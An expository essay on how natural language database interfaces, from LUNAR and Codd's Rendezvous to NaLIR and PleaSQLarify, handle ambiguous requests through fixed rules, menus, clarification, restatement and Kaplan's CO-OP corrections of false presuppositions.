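# Ambiguous Requests to Databases and What They Teach About AI Systems That Infer Intent

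## How a database question can be misunderstood

A natural language interface to a database, or database interface for short, is a program that uses data stored in tables to answer questions typed in ordinary language. A manager can type "Who works in sales?" and get a list of names without knowing how the data are organised or how to write a formal query. Researchers have built such programs since the early 1960s. Since the late 2010s, they have usually called the programs' central task text-to-SQL, which means translating a request in ordinary language into SQL, the standard language for querying databases.

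A question in English often has more than one meaning, but a database query has exactly one, so a program that translates questions into queries has to choose a meaning. If it chooses the wrong one, the query still runs and returns an answer, so the mistake can go unnoticed. Any AI system that acts on a person's words faces this difficulty. It is unusually easy to study with databases because a researcher can write each meaning as a query, run them all and compare the results.

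### Tables, schemas and queries

Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch (1995), in *Natural Language Interfaces to Databases*, a survey of the field up to the mid-1990s, explain the basics with a company database of two tables. One lists employees:

| employee | department | phone |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson | sales | 2317 |
| Richardson | accounting | 2554 |

The other lists departments:

| department | manager | city |
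|---|---|---|
| sales | Ferguson | London |
| accounting | Richardson | Bristol |

The schema is the description of this structure: which tables exist, what columns they have, and how they are linked (here, through the department column). No row pairs Thompson with a manager. To find Thompson's manager, the database has to look up Thompson's department in one table and that department's manager in the other. In SQL the request looks like this:

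```
SELECT departments.manager
FROM employees, departments
WHERE employees.department = departments.department
AND employees.employee = 'Thompson'
```

The first line names the column to return, and the second names the tables to use. The third line joins the tables, which means it matches rows that share a department. The last line keeps only Thompson's row, so the answer is Ferguson.

By the 1990s most interfaces produced such a query in stages. A parser worked out the grammatical structure of the question. A second module turned that structure into a logical statement without table names, roughly "find every M such that M manages some department D and Thompson works in D". A third module replaced "manages" and "works in" with the columns that hold those facts, and wrote the query.

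A database query can differ greatly from the question it answers. *Natural language interfaces to databases* (Copestake and Sparck Jones, 1990) gives the example "Who teaches Smith mathematics?", asked of a university database that has no column for who teaches whom. The query has to find the courses Smith takes, keep those that count as mathematics, and look up their lecturers. Someone must have supplied the interface with the facts that Basic Maths and Algebra are both mathematics and that teaching Smith means giving a course on which Smith is registered, because neither fact is in the question or the schema.

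### A short history

The first landmark was LUNAR, which Woods (1978) describes in *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* as a research prototype built with NASA support to let geologists query some 13,000 entries of chemical analyses of moon rocks and soil. A geologist could ask for the average concentration of aluminum in high-alkali rocks without knowing the database's codes for either. LADDER came out of a research programme that SRI International began in 1976 to give nontechnical people access to complex data. According to SRI's *A Ladder User's Guide (Revised)*, it answered questions about naval command and control information held on several computers by planning the queries, choosing which machine should process each one, and connecting to those machines over the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. LADDER's developers built its grammar from the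 concepts of its subject matter, so they had to write a new one for every new application.

In the 1980s companies began to sell natural language interfaces to databases. Johnson (1985), in the market report *Natural Language Computing*, counted about 70 installations a year of the leading product, Intellect, between 1981 and 1984, and twice that rate afterwards. Johnson expected a natural language interface to be a standard option for database software by 1987. But a decade after that forecast, Androutsopoulos and colleagues found that people still treated these interfaces as "research or exotic systems". The researchers blamed the success of forms and graphical screens, along with problems inherent in the interfaces.

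Interest in natural language interfaces to databases revived after 2017. Koutrika (2024), in *Natural Language Data Interfaces*, traces the revival to neural networks that treat turning a question into a query as translation between two languages, and to WikiSQL and Spider, two large collections of questions paired with SQL on which developers could train them. These networks take the question and the names of tables and columns as input and predict the query. Large language models now do the same work with far less preparation for each database. With every technique, systems have still had to choose among possible meanings. Quamar, Efthymiou and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Interfaces to Data*, call working out the user's intent the most critical and challenging step, and note that several interpretations may be valid.

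### Where the ambiguity comes from

An interpretation is a possible meaning of a request that is precise enough to run as a query. A request is ambiguous when its wording and context fit two or more interpretations that would return different results. Intent recovery means working out which interpretation the user meant.

Many requests that are clear to people are ambiguous to a program. In "List all employees in the company with a driving licence", a reader immediately understands that the employees hold the licences. A program needs a stored fact, that only persons have driving licences, to rule out the company as the holder. If "driving" were changed to "export", the company would be the likely holder. Linguists call this a problem of modifier attachment, meaning that it is unclear which part of the sentence the last phrase belongs to. Johnson cites a long phrase about a man under a tree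 near a road. Any reader can understand it easily, but it is said to have 429 readings based on grammar alone.

Stored facts do not always resolve an ambiguity. In "List all employees in the division making shoes", "making shoes" can describe either the division or the employees, and the wording doesn't show which is meant. If the division also makes bags, the first reading returns everybody in it and the second leaves out the bag makers.

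Words such as "every" and "some" raise a question of scope. "Has every student taken some course?" can mean that each student has taken at least one course, possibly a different one each time:

∀ student ∃ course: taken(student, course)

Or it can mean that there is a single course which all the students have taken:

∃ course ∀ student: taken(student, course)

If one student has taken only algebra and another only physics, the answer is yes on the first reading and no on the second. Knowledge of the database sometimes resolves this kind of ambiguity. "Which courses does every lecturer teach?" could mean the courses that all lecturers share or a separate list for each lecturer. Copestake and Sparck Jones note that only the second reading makes sense if every course has exactly one lecturer and the user knows this. A user who believes that courses are shared may well have meant the first.

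In a database question, the word "and" often means "or". No applicant normally lives in two states, so a request for applicants who live in California and Arizona should return people from either. Templeton and Burger's 1983 paper, *Problems in Natural-Language Interface to DSMS with Examples from EUFID*, describes how their interface, EUFID, changed "and" to "or" when it joined two values of the same column. That is safe for a column like state of residence, where each person has one value, but in a column of programming languages the same rule would turn a search for people who know both Fortran and C into a search for people who know either. The rule also doesn't resolve "Which minority and female applicants know Fortran?", which may ask for women who belong to a minority or for everyone in at least one of the two groups.

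The meaning of a follow-up question can depend on the questions before it. Templeton and Burger imagine a user who asks which applicants know Fortran and C, then "Which of them live in California?", then "In Nevada?", and then "How many know Pascal?". The last question could be about all the applicants or only the ones in Nevada. Pronouns can be ambiguous in the same way. A simple program takes "it" or "they" to mean the most recently mentioned thing that fits the grammar and the sense, which is usually right.

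Some words are vague. A "large company" may have high sales or many employees. LDC-1, an interface from the 1980s, prompted whoever installed it to define every such pairing of adjective and noun in advance. The program then had a single definition to use, but a user who had never seen it might have the other meaning in mind.

A word can also match more than one column. In EUFID's dictionary, "New York" was both a city and a state, so a request for applicants from New York could refer to either the city column or the state column. Searching by state would also return applicants from Buffalo.

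Finally, a question may not fully specify a calculation. One of EUFID's databases recorded shipments between companies, and Templeton and Burger discuss the question "What company shipped more than the average amount of light freight in 1980?". They stress that the condition on the year has to appear twice in the query, once for the shipments and once for the average. Without the second, the program compares 1980 shipments with an average over all the years on record. Their query also compares single shipments, though the user might have meant company totals, a choice they do not discuss. Suppose Colonial sent ten loads of 5 tons and Supreme sent one of 20. The average load is about 6.4 tons, and only Supreme exceeds it. The average total per company is 35 tons, and only Colonial exceeds that. Both readings are fair, and requests to current language models leave the same kind of choice open.

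### Three outcomes

A request can fail visibly, with the program returning an error or a message that it cannot interpret the question. Such failures were common in early interfaces and exasperated people. Androutsopoulos and colleagues mention one program, MASQUE, that could answer a question about countries "bordering the Baltic and bordering Sweden" but not one about countries "bordering the Baltic and Sweden". Users knew they had no answer, but they could not tell whether the program's grammar did not cover their wording or its database lacked the information, so they might go on rephrasing questions about salaries to a program that held no salary data.

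The program may also return a correct answer, meaning one that fits the interpretation the user meant, though sometimes only by luck. A program makes a silent choice when it picks one interpretation without telling the user there were others, and such choices are often right.

When a system silently makes the wrong choice, the result is a silent misinterpretation, which looks fine but answers a different request. Androutsopoulos and colleagues retell a case from the 1980s in which somebody asked an interface for "titles of employees in los angeles". The program matched patterns of words, and it read "in" as the postal code for Indiana. It therefore treated the question as one about employees and states, and reported the state where each employee worked, without raising an error.

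This error was absurd enough to be fairly harmless, since anyone who asks for job titles and gets a column of states will notice. If the program had kept the titles and used Indiana only to select the employees, the user would have received real job titles belonging to the wrong people, which would have been harder to notice.

In an example from Templeton and Burger, a user asks a relational database to "List applicants and their interviews". The database joins the two tables and leaves out applicants who have had no interview. The output has the right columns and every line is true, but a manager using it to check who still had to be interviewed would find nobody. Templeton and Burger think the user more likely wanted all the applicants, with interviews where there were any.

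A person who can read SQL might catch this by looking at the query. But these interfaces are meant for people who can't read SQL and don't know the schema. Copestake and Sparck Jones argue that hiding the structure of the database is the main advantage of natural language. These users have only the answer to go by, and since they didn't know it beforehand, they may suspect a wildly wrong number but will not suspect a plausible one. In a report otherwise optimistic about the commercial prospects of these products, Johnson listed among their drawbacks that an ambiguous request could produce commands the user had not wanted and did not know about.

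Silent misinterpretations are also hard for researchers to count. In a 1971 demonstration, LUNAR answered 78% of questions correctly. Another 12% failed because of clerical errors, such as mistakes in the dictionary, and 10% failed because of serious parsing or interpretation problems. Woods sorts the failures by cause, so readers cannot tell from these percentages how many a geologist would have noticed.

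A program with better language processing can accept almost any phrasing, so it rejects fewer questions, but it will answer some of the newly accepted ones incorrectly. The survey *NLI4DB* (Liu and Xu, 2025) adds that language models are opaque, which makes it hard to determine whether their results match what the user intended.

### What a program can do about it

The simplest way for a program to handle an ambiguous request is to choose a reading by a fixed rule. It can follow word order, so that when "every student" comes before "some course", each student can have a different course. An interface called PRE attached a clause beginning with "who" or "whose" to the nearest available noun. Given a request for an employee "hired by a recruiter whose salary is greater than $3,000", it applied the salary condition to the recruiter. Such rules are right much of the time, but when they are wrong,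 the program misinterprets the request without alerting the user.

A designer can instead restrict what people can enter. PRE accepted only questions built to one fixed pattern. Users of NLMENU, another system of the 1980s, assembled a sentence from menus ("Find", "color", "and", "name", "of", "parts") rather than typing it. After each choice, the program offered only words that could continue a sentence it could process. This prevents spelling mistakes and shows people what they can ask, but it makes long questions tedious. The program can always interpret the finished sentence, but the user may interpret it differently if the designer did not word the menus carefully.

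Refusal, or abstention, means declining to answer because the program is not sure enough of the meaning or of the answer. The user sees that the program has failed, whereas a guess might have misread the question without the user noticing. But refusal also leaves unanswered some questions that a guess would have got right. This matters commercially, as Johnson thought an interface had to parse at least 90% of queries before users would accept it.

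A program that has found several interpretations of a question can also answer all of them. When somebody asked Parlance, a commercial interface from the research company BBN, for "the average salary of blacks and hispanics", it printed two tables. One gave $42,481.81 for 11 Black employees and $45,230.00 for 10 Hispanic employees, and the other gave a single average of $43,790.47 for all 21. The user could see that the question had two readings and how the answers differed. The method suits a question with two readings and short answers, but three independent ambiguities of two readings each would produce eight sets of tables.

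The program can also ask the user to clarify, for instance by paraphrasing each reading of the request about the division making shoes and letting the user choose. This takes the user time and, like refusing or giving multiple answers, works only if the program has detected the ambiguity. The pattern matcher that read "in" as Indiana, for example, found only one reading, so it had no alternatives to show the user.

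With restatement, the program shows the user, in its own words, how it interpreted the request, whether or not it has found anything doubtful. ASK, an interface of the early 1980s, did this for pronouns. When a user typed "What is it?", it echoed the question with "the ship whose destination is unknown" in place of "it". IBM's TQA went further and translated the finished SQL query back into English, so that a mistake made at any stage of the translation could show up. Rendezvous, the 1970s system of the database pioneer Edgar Codd, would not run the query until the user was satisfied with the restatement. Restatement relies on clear wording and a user who reads it closely. Copestake and Sparck Jones, trying to spell out the two meanings of their question about lecturers and courses, remark on how difficult it is to phrase such things unambiguously.

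## Rendezvous: confirming the meaning before running the query

Codd designed Rendezvous for people who would never learn a query language. As a researcher at IBM, he had already proposed the relational model, in which a database consists of tables and people can ask for data without knowing how the computer stores it. But they still had to ask in a formal notation. In *Seven Steps to Rendezvous with the Casual User* (1974), he planned a program that would let them ask in English. Codd warned designers not to assume that a casual user "remembers anything he may have learned from his previous interactions" with the system (quoted in jpmonteiro's essay *Codd's Dream*). Someone who remembers nothing cannot learn which phrasings work, so the program has to find out what the person means each time.

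Codd's seven steps, in plainer words, were:

1. Choose a simple model for the data, which for Codd meant tables.
2. Translate each request into a high-level logical language.
3. Let the program ask clarifying questions, within a limited scope.
4. Have the program restate the request in its own words.
5. Keep the work of formulating the query separate from the search of the database.
6. Fall back on multiple-choice questions when free text fails.
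7. Let people define new terms.

The first two steps make the translation manageable, and the next four are about reaching agreement with the user. Codd's plan used natural language, with multiple choice as a fallback. In their 1974 paper on SEQUEL, the forerunner of SQL, Boyce and Chamberlin likewise named natural language and menu selection as the most viable options for people unwilling to learn a query language.

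Four years later, Codd, Arnold and colleagues (1978) presented an experimental version in *RENDEZVOUS Version 1*, calling it a "query formulation system". The name fits because most of the design concerns what happens before the search. A companion IBM report, *Casting the Rendezvous Analyzer Rules into Augmented Transition Network Form* (1978), describes the program's English analyser as a set of rules for transforming phrases. Such rules can work on individual phrases in a sentence that the program cannot analyse as a whole, and a partial analysis is enough to start a conversation with the user.

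### One request, step by step

Suppose a manager with a database of job applicants types "I'm after New York people with Fortran and decent experience". The program picks out "New York", "Fortran" and "experience", but cannot interpret "I'm after". It finds New York in two columns, so it asks whether the manager means the city or the state. The manager types "state".

The program has no definition of "decent", so it asks how much experience the applicants should have. The manager replies "enough to run a project". The program cannot turn that into a number, so it offers a menu instead: under two years, two to five years, or more than five. The manager picks the last.

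The program restates the request: find the name of every applicant who lives in the state of New York, knows Fortran, and has more than five years of work experience. But the manager wanted five years of Fortran experience. If the manager notices the difference and corrects it, the program restates the request again. It sends the query to the database only when the manager accepts the wording.

The program asked about "New York" and "decent" because it had detected a problem with each. It detected none with "experience", which it could match to only one column. The restatement still gave the manager a chance to catch that misreading. Templeton and Burger describe Rendezvous as addressing the problem of certainty about the machine's interpretation, and most of that certainty has to come from the restatement. That depends on the manager reading "work experience" closely enough to see that the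 words are wrong.

Confirming the meaning first slows the answer, since even a manager whose request was clear from the start has to read a sentence and approve it. Because Codd separated formulation from search, the manager also decides without seeing any results, and so cannot notice a misunderstanding from an odd-looking list of names.

### An objection from Texas Instruments

In 1983, Thompson, Ross and colleagues at Texas Instruments argued in *Building Usable Menu-Based Natural Language Interfaces To Databases* that users have trouble comparing a restatement of their question with their original phrasing. They also argued that when a program paraphrases each reading of an ambiguous question, people often have trouble choosing the one they want.

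They gave no figures for either claim, but the difficulty is plausible. The manager in the example knows what "experience" was supposed to mean and may read that meaning into the restatement. Two paraphrases of a long question may differ only in where one clause appears, and the user has to work out how that changes the meaning.

The group had firmer evidence about another difficulty. Harry Tennant, a member, had evaluated PLANES, a University of Illinois interface that could also ask for clarification when it had interpreted only part of a question. Tennant gave people a training session on what PLANES could and could not do, then gave them problems to solve with it. People failed to solve many of the problems, even though these corresponded to fairly straightforward queries that PLANES could handle.

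PLANES had an error rate of about one third even on simple queries. People concluded that harder ones would fail and did not try them, although PLANES could have handled many. They also could not tell an unknown phrasing from an unknown concept, so they did not know whether to reword a question or give up. Practice did not help much, because nothing in the program's behaviour showed what its limits were.

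Thompson and colleagues considered three remedies and found fault with all of them. Training shuts out newcomers, and occasional users will forget what they learned. Wider coverage means collecting the questions that the program rejected and extending the grammar to fit them, but the result is patchy, so a user who sees one phrasing work cannot infer that a similar one will. The developer also never knows when the grammar is finished. The group rejected the third remedy, clarification as in Rendezvous, because of the trouble with restatements.

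Tennant's findings bear only indirectly on that last objection. Users of PLANES lost confidence because it failed so often. Tennant's results, as Thompson and colleagues report them, do not show how often people accepted a wrong restatement, or what would have happened if a program with better coverage had asked them to check one.

### Building the sentence from menus

The group's alternative was NLMENU, in which people build a sentence from menus. Items that cannot come next stay visible but inactive, so the user can see everything the program covers. A user who has built "Find parts whose part color is" gets a menu of colours. With a map database, the user can draw a rectangle on a map at the corresponding step instead of typing coordinates.

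This removes both problems Tennant found. The program never rejects a phrasing, and if no menu includes salaries, the user can see that the interface doesn't cover them.

The designers also removed several sources of ambiguity in advance. Each menu item has only one translation within a grammatical category, so "New York" cannot stand for both a city and a state. Phrases repeat the noun they describe, as in "whose course department is", which is stilted but makes clear whose department is meant. Users change a value in an earlier question by pointing at it. In LADDER, the Navy interface of the 1970s, people could instead type a fragment such as "30 knots" to rerun a question with a new speed. Thompson and colleagues note that a bare "20" would be ambiguous after a request for ships with a status of 10 and a speed over 30, because it could replace either number.

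For sentences that mix "and" with "or", the designers adopted a fixed rule from programming languages, in which "and" binds more tightly. A request for parts that are red or come from Paris and weigh more than 10 therefore returns all red parts, plus the parts from Paris that weigh more than 10, so someone who wanted only heavy parts would also get some light red ones. The designers allowed parentheses to override the rule, and they report that their experiment confirmed that people learn it easily. But when users have not learned the rule, the program still chooses a meaning without telling them.

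Some structural ambiguity survives even in sentences that people build from menus. Consider a request for courses that are prerequisites of computer science courses, with a further condition that the credits equal 3. The condition can apply to the computer science courses or to their prerequisites. When the user tries to run such a sentence, NLMENU lists the readings and marks the difference with numbers and indentation. Slightly simplified, the first reading looks like this:

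```
Find courses that are prerequisites of courses
    (1) whose department is Computer Science
    and (2) whose credits are 3
```

And the second like this:

```
Find courses
    (1) that are prerequisites of courses
        whose department is Computer Science
    and (2) whose credits are 3
```

Suppose a 4-credit calculus course is the prerequisite for a 3-credit computer science course in algorithms, and a 3-credit programming course is the prerequisite for a 4-credit computer science course in compilers. The first reading returns calculus and the second returns programming. NLMENU keeps the user's words and changes only the layout, so the user doesn't have to compare two new sentences with the original. It also doesn't need a separate program to write paraphrases.

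Thompson and colleagues tested NLMENU in pilot studies using Tennant's method, and report that every participant solved every problem. They do not say how many people or problems there were. Participants said the phrasing was sometimes stilted but that they had no difficulty finding it. These results are good evidence that menus remove the frustration Tennant saw with PLANES, but weaker evidence about the indented readings, because Thompson and colleagues do not report how often users had to choose between two readings or whether users chose correctly.

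Database size also limits the method. People began to have trouble finding the right item when there were more than about 10 tables, or when tables had more than about 20 columns. A large company database easily exceeds both figures.

### What the field trials counted

IBM's TQA was one of the few interfaces of the period used by people with real work to do. In *Operating Statistics for The Transformational Question Answering System*, Damerau reports on its use during 1978 in the planning department of White Plains, New York. The planners had a file of about 10,000 parcels of land. Before TQA, a new kind of question required a special program from the city's computing centre, which took so long that people seldom asked for one. During the 1974 petrol shortage, somebody had searched the file by hand for every petrol station so that the police could direct traffic there.

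A planner using TQA could type "Where are the gas stations in traffic zone 579?" The program turned "gas stations" into a land-use code and found two grammatical structures for the question, one attaching the traffic zone to the stations and the other attaching it to the whole sentence. Only the first led to a complete analysis. The program then had to interpret location in two ways, because the database kept a parcel's address and its traffic zone in different columns. It printed five addresses. Damerau's diagram of the process shows the question's logical form going to the database without the planner first confirming it.

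Over the year the planners asked 788 questions, and TQA completed 513 of them, or 65%. Another 119 failed when the program looked up their words in its dictionary. The completion rate rose from 40% in January to 71% in March, the busiest month, but the program was changing because Damerau's group tried to repair it whenever a question failed. A planner who could not get an answer might also telephone a developer. Usage fell to eight questions in December, after a new director had changed the department's work.

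Most of the questions came from one member of the department, its appointed liaison with IBM. The planners knew their files well, in many cases down to the numerical codes, so they were better placed than Codd's casual user to notice a suspicious answer. We cannot tell from the number of completed questions whether they ever missed a wrong answer, because a question the system silently misinterpreted would also run to completion.

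Comparisons with SQL had mixed results. In a field evaluation that Jarke and colleagues published in 1985, people using a natural language interface with about 800 grammar rules performed poorly next to people using SQL. Androutsopoulos and colleagues describe an experiment in which 55 people, from novices to programmers, received some training and then queried a database with SQL, with a graphical interface and in natural language. No method was best overall, but natural language seemed to do better on questions that combined data from many tables and on questions unlike those in the training. The experimenters measured how many queries people completed successfully and how long each took, so again we don't know how many of the failures people noticed.

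Meanwhile, designers kept using restatement. *The REMIT System for Paraphrasing Relational Query Expressions into Natural Language* (Lowden and De Roeck, 1986) described a University of Essex program that translated formal queries back into English so that people could verify them. It worked alongside a commercial interface from the British computer company ICL. A paraphrase can expose a mistake in the translation, but it does not make users any better at comparing the paraphrase with what they meant.

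### NaLIR: choosing one piece at a time

In 2014, four decades after Codd's plan for Rendezvous, *Constructing an Interactive Natural Language Interface for Relational Databases* counted the errors that people noticed. Li and Jagadish tested their interface, NaLIR, with and without a dialogue about its interpretation of the user's request.

NaLIR resolves the ambiguities it classifies as easy without asking the user. For each hard one, it offers up to five options and uses the most likely one unless the user picks another. Li and Jagadish chose this design because ambiguities multiply, so a complex question can have hundreds of readings, many of them nearly alike. Four choices with five options each can distinguish 625 readings, too many for anyone to compare as paraphrases.

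The dialogue has three stages. In one of their examples, a user asks for authors who have more papers than Bob in VLDB after 2000.

First, NaLIR matches words to the database. VLDB is the name of both a conference and a journal, so NaLIR picks the conference and shows the journal as an alternative. Next, it offers possible structures for the sentence, each worded in English. Finally, it fills in what the user left out. "More papers than Bob" has to become a comparison of two counts, and NaLIR assumes that Bob's count should also include only VLDB papers after 2000. It shows the added wording and lets the user cancel it.

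That last assumption can change the answer. Suppose Bob has written 40 papers, 5 of which appeared at VLDB after 2000. Under NaLIR's interpretation, the answer includes an author with 6 such papers. If the user meant to compare with everything Bob has written, that author should be excluded. Whenever the user changes a choice, NaLIR reworks the later stages and updates the results.

Li and Jagadish recruited 14 people who knew little about formal query languages to query a database of academic publications. The researchers described the tasks in Chinese and had the participants, who were fluent in Chinese and English, compose their questions in English, because an English description would have given away the wording. Each person used NaLIR without the dialogue, then NaLIR with it, and finally a website built for searching the same data, with three minutes per task.

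| | NaLIR without dialogue | NaLIR with dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks solved | 26 of 32 | 34 of 34 |
| Medium tasks solved | 23 of 34 | 34 of 34 |
| Hard tasks solved | 15 of 32 | 20 of 30 |
| Average time on solved hard tasks | 51 seconds | 103 seconds |

Without the dialogue, participants noticed only 7 of 32 wrong results. (The paper's table of solved tasks implies 34 failures, which would make the share slightly smaller.) In five of those seven cases, they noticed because the result was empty. Most of the errors they missed were in totals, averages and similar figures, which a person cannot check by looking. No one who noticed an error managed to reword the question successfully in the time allowed.

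With the dialogue, participants solved 88 of 98 tasks and accepted a wrong answer in only four of the 10 they failed. Without it, they had accepted about 25 wrong answers over the same number of tasks. This is the best evidence here that showing people an interpretation helps them, and it counts against the broad form of the Texas Instruments objection. Some of the gain may come from practice, because everyone used the version without the dialogue first. The dialogue also offered alternatives as well as explanations, so the study cannot show how well people would do with a single restatement to accept or reject, as in Rendezvous.

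Without the dialogue, 15 failures came from matching a word to the wrong thing in the database and 19 from the structure of the sentence. With the dialogue, the matching errors disappeared because people knew, for example, whether VLDB meant the conference or the journal. Ten structural failures remained, all in hard tasks, and in some of these the right structure was not among the five options offered.

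Li and Jagadish attribute the four errors that users accepted to ambiguity in NaLIR's explanations. A narrower form of the objection holds here. An English restatement can have two meanings, and the user may approve one while the program uses the other.

### PleaSQLarify: comparing what the queries return

Language models have made it easy to produce alternative interpretations of a request. *PLEASQLARIFY* (Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2026) uses one to generate about 50 SQL queries for a single request, then helps the user narrow them down. As a reason to expect that this will often be necessary, the paper cites CoSQL, a collection of 2,459 conversations in which people asked SQL experts for queries. About 32% of them contained a request that the experts had to clarify because they could not settle its meaning from the wording.

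PleaSQLarify runs the candidate queries on a database and groups those that return similar results. This matters because two queries can look different and do the same thing, and asking a user to choose between them would waste the user's time. It then looks for clauses that set one group apart, by a measure called lift:

lift = (share of queries in the group with the clause) ÷ (share of all queries with it)

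If 8 of the 10 queries in a group sort films by length, and only 10 of all 50 do, the lift is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, so sorting by length is characteristic of that group. The program shows the user yes-or-no choices about whether the query should contain certain clauses, starting with the most informative. After each answer, it removes the candidates that don't fit and regroups the rest. The user can also look at a map of all the candidates, inspect their results and select some directly. Unlike Rendezvous, PleaSQLarify and NaLIR show results while the user is still deciding, which is harmless when the queries only read data.

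Chan and colleagues tried it with 12 computer science graduate students and professionals. Each worked through up to five ambiguous requests about film databases. They first said aloud what they thought a request meant, then explored the alternatives and tried to steer the program to the meaning they had stated. They completed 84.4% of all subtasks, counting partial solutions.

Four of the 12 said they had not realised a request was ambiguous until they saw the alternatives. One request asked for "all the action movies and romantic comedies lasting 2 hours". The intended ambiguity was whether the length also applies to the action films. While exploring it, one participant noticed that "lasting 2 hours" could itself mean exactly two hours or longer. A program that asked only about the ambiguity its designers had in mind would have missed this second one, and so would a user with only one restatement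 to read.

Participants found steering harder than noticing. Seven of the 12 failed at least once to find the interpretation they had originally stated, but settled on another they found satisfactory when the researchers prompted them to consider alternatives. Five participants also came across queries they preferred to their original idea, in some cases when the original was available. One, for instance, decided to add the film's title to a list of ratings.

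Part of this is useful, because people often don't know exactly what they want until they see some options. But a user may also settle for an available query because the intended one is missing. PleaSQLarify can offer only what the language model generated at the start, and one participant who repeatedly wanted to see all the columns rarely found that option. Another described the experience as "validating more, rather than being in control". The researchers could tell that people had ended up with a different interpretation only because they had asked them to state their own first. In ordinary use there would be no such record, so satisfied users who had worked out what they wanted would look the same as those who had settled.

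The study did not measure how often participants would have caught a wrong interpretation if the program had presented it as the answer. All the participants could read some SQL, and they chose between pieces of SQL, such as a column to select or a table to join. Chan and colleagues suggest that a version for people who can't read SQL could present the same choices as questions in ordinary language. Those questions would need wording that users could not misread, which NaLIR's did not always have.

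## CO-OP: correct answers that mislead

A program can interpret a question exactly as the user meant it, return a true answer, and still leave the user believing something false. Kaplan's 1978 University of Pennsylvania paper, *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions*, illustrates this with an imagined exchange about a course called CIS500. A user asks which students got an F in the course in spring 1977, and the program returns an empty list. The user asks whether anyone failed, and the program answers no. The user probably now thinks the whole class passed, but when they ask how many people passed, the program answers zero. The user has to ask a fourth question, whether the university gave CIS500 that spring, to learn that it did not.

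All four answers are true, and the program has interpreted every question correctly. Restating the question, as Codd planned, would not have helped, because the user would have approved "find the students with an F in CIS500 in spring 1977". Kaplan called this behaviour stonewalling and thought most natural language systems did it, because their designers assumed that a correct, direct answer was always cooperative. Kaplan's database interface, CO-OP, could detect and correct some of the false beliefs behind such questions.

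### What a question gives away

Kaplan's explanation starts from the convention that, in cooperative conversation, a question should leave the listener a choice of direct answers. A questioner who thought only one answer was possible would have no reason to ask. The listener can therefore infer some of the questioner's beliefs from the question.

Every direct answer to the question "What day does John go to his weekly piano lesson?" implies that John takes weekly piano lessons. If he doesn't, no direct answer is correct. Linguists call this implied proposition a presupposition of the question.

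"Did Sandy pass the prelims?" works a little differently. "Yes" implies that Sandy took the exams, but "no" does not, since a person who never sat an exam did not pass it. The question therefore has a correct answer even if Sandy stayed at home. But anyone who knew that Sandy had stayed at home would already know the answer and would not ask. Kaplan called this kind of proposition a presumption. One proposition entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, so the two definitions are:

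- A question presupposes P if every direct answer entails P.
- A question presumes P if every direct answer, with at most one exception, entails P.

Every presupposition is thus also a presumption. Kaplan's examples show what happens when the belief is false:

| Question | Belief behind it | Correct direct answer if the belief is false |
|---|---|---|
| What day does John go to his weekly piano lesson? | John has a weekly lesson | There is none |
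| Did Sandy pass the prelims? | Sandy sat the exams | "No" |
| How many Bloody Marys did Bill down at the banquet? | The banquet had hard liquor | "Zero" |
| Which departments that sell knives also sell blade sharpeners? | Some departments sell knives | "None" |

In the bottom three rows, the program can give a true answer that misleads the user. If it answers "None" to the question about knives, the user will assume that some departments sell knives, since a cooperative person would have said so if none did. Kaplan's remedy is a corrective indirect response, such as "No departments sell knives", which removes the false belief and lets the user work out the direct answer.

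The convention holds only for sincere questions. An auditor who suspects CIS500 never ran might ask who failed it to see what the database contains. But telling the auditor there was no such course does no harm, so there is little risk in designing a program to assume its users are sincere.

### Finding the false belief

These definitions don't give a program a practical way to find presumptions, because it would have to consider every possible answer and everything each answer entails. Kaplan found a shortcut for database questions, which usually name several sets of things and link them. A user who mentions linguistics courses normally believes there are some.

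For "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?", CO-OP builds a graph of four sets:

```
(1) students --- (2) Fs --- (3) courses --- (4) Linguistics
```

The lines stand for the links in the sentence: students got Fs, the Fs were in courses, and the courses belong to Linguistics. CO-OP turns the whole graph into a query and runs it. If the query finds any students, CO-OP lists them with their courses and stops.

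If the result is empty, CO-OP runs each connected part of the graph as a query of its own. Students and Fs form a connected part. Students and courses do not, because the Fs lie between them. The graph has nine connected parts smaller than the whole, and each has its own correction. Suppose the database holds students, a linguistics department, and plenty of Fs in other subjects, but no linguistics courses:

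| Part | Reply if this part is empty | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I don't know of any students." | Not empty |
| 2 | "I don't know of any Fs." | Not empty |
| 3 | "I don't know of any courses." | Not empty |
| 4 | "I don't know of any Linguistics." | Not empty |
| 1, 2 | "I don't know of any students that got Fs." | Not empty |
| 2, 3 | "I don't know of any Fs in courses." | Not empty |
| 3, 4 | "I don't know of any Linguistics courses." | Empty |
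| 1, 2, 3 | "I don't know of any students that got Fs in courses." | Not empty |
| 2, 3, 4 | "I don't know of any Fs in Linguistics courses." | Empty |

Two parts of the query are empty, "linguistics courses" and "Fs in linguistics courses", but the second is empty only because there are no linguistics courses. CO-OP corrects the empty part that contains no smaller empty part, so it replies that it doesn't know of any linguistics courses.

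The extra work is small. A chain of n sets has n(n + 1)/2 − 1 connected parts smaller than the whole, so a question that mentions six sets would need at most 20 further queries. CO-OP runs them only after an empty result, so questions that return results take no longer than before.

Kaplan demonstrated CO-OP on a working database at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, which tracked computer users, projects and research sponsors. In the sample session, a hypothetical head of a computer science department is looking for research money and asks who sponsors active projects in mass storage. CO-OP replies that it has no record of any projects in mass storage, so the user can stop looking for their sponsors. Later the user asks what NASA Headquarters sponsors in numerical methods. The result is empty again, but CO-OP finds no false belief to correct, so it gives the negative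 answer and lists everything NASA Headquarters sponsors in other areas.

CO-OP needs only the structure of the user's sentence, a dictionary that links words to the stored data, and the database itself. It does not need a rule stating that a course must run before a student can fail it. Kaplan could therefore move the correction procedure to another database without changing it, whereas many language programs of the time depended on large amounts of hand-coded knowledge about their subject. CO-OP also builds its corrections from the user's sentence, so they use the user's own terms.

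But CO-OP can find only the beliefs that a question's wording expresses. The question about Bloody Marys does not mention hard liquor, so CO-OP could at best report that it had no record of Bloody Marys at the banquet. To infer that there was no hard liquor, it would need the kind of world knowledge that Kaplan designed it to do without.

### False beliefs behind a full answer

CO-OP also had a larger limitation. In *Planning Responses From High-Level Goals*, a doctoral thesis that reviews this research, Cheikes (1992) notes that CO-OP ran its checks only when the database returned a null answer, so a false belief behind any other answer went uncorrected.

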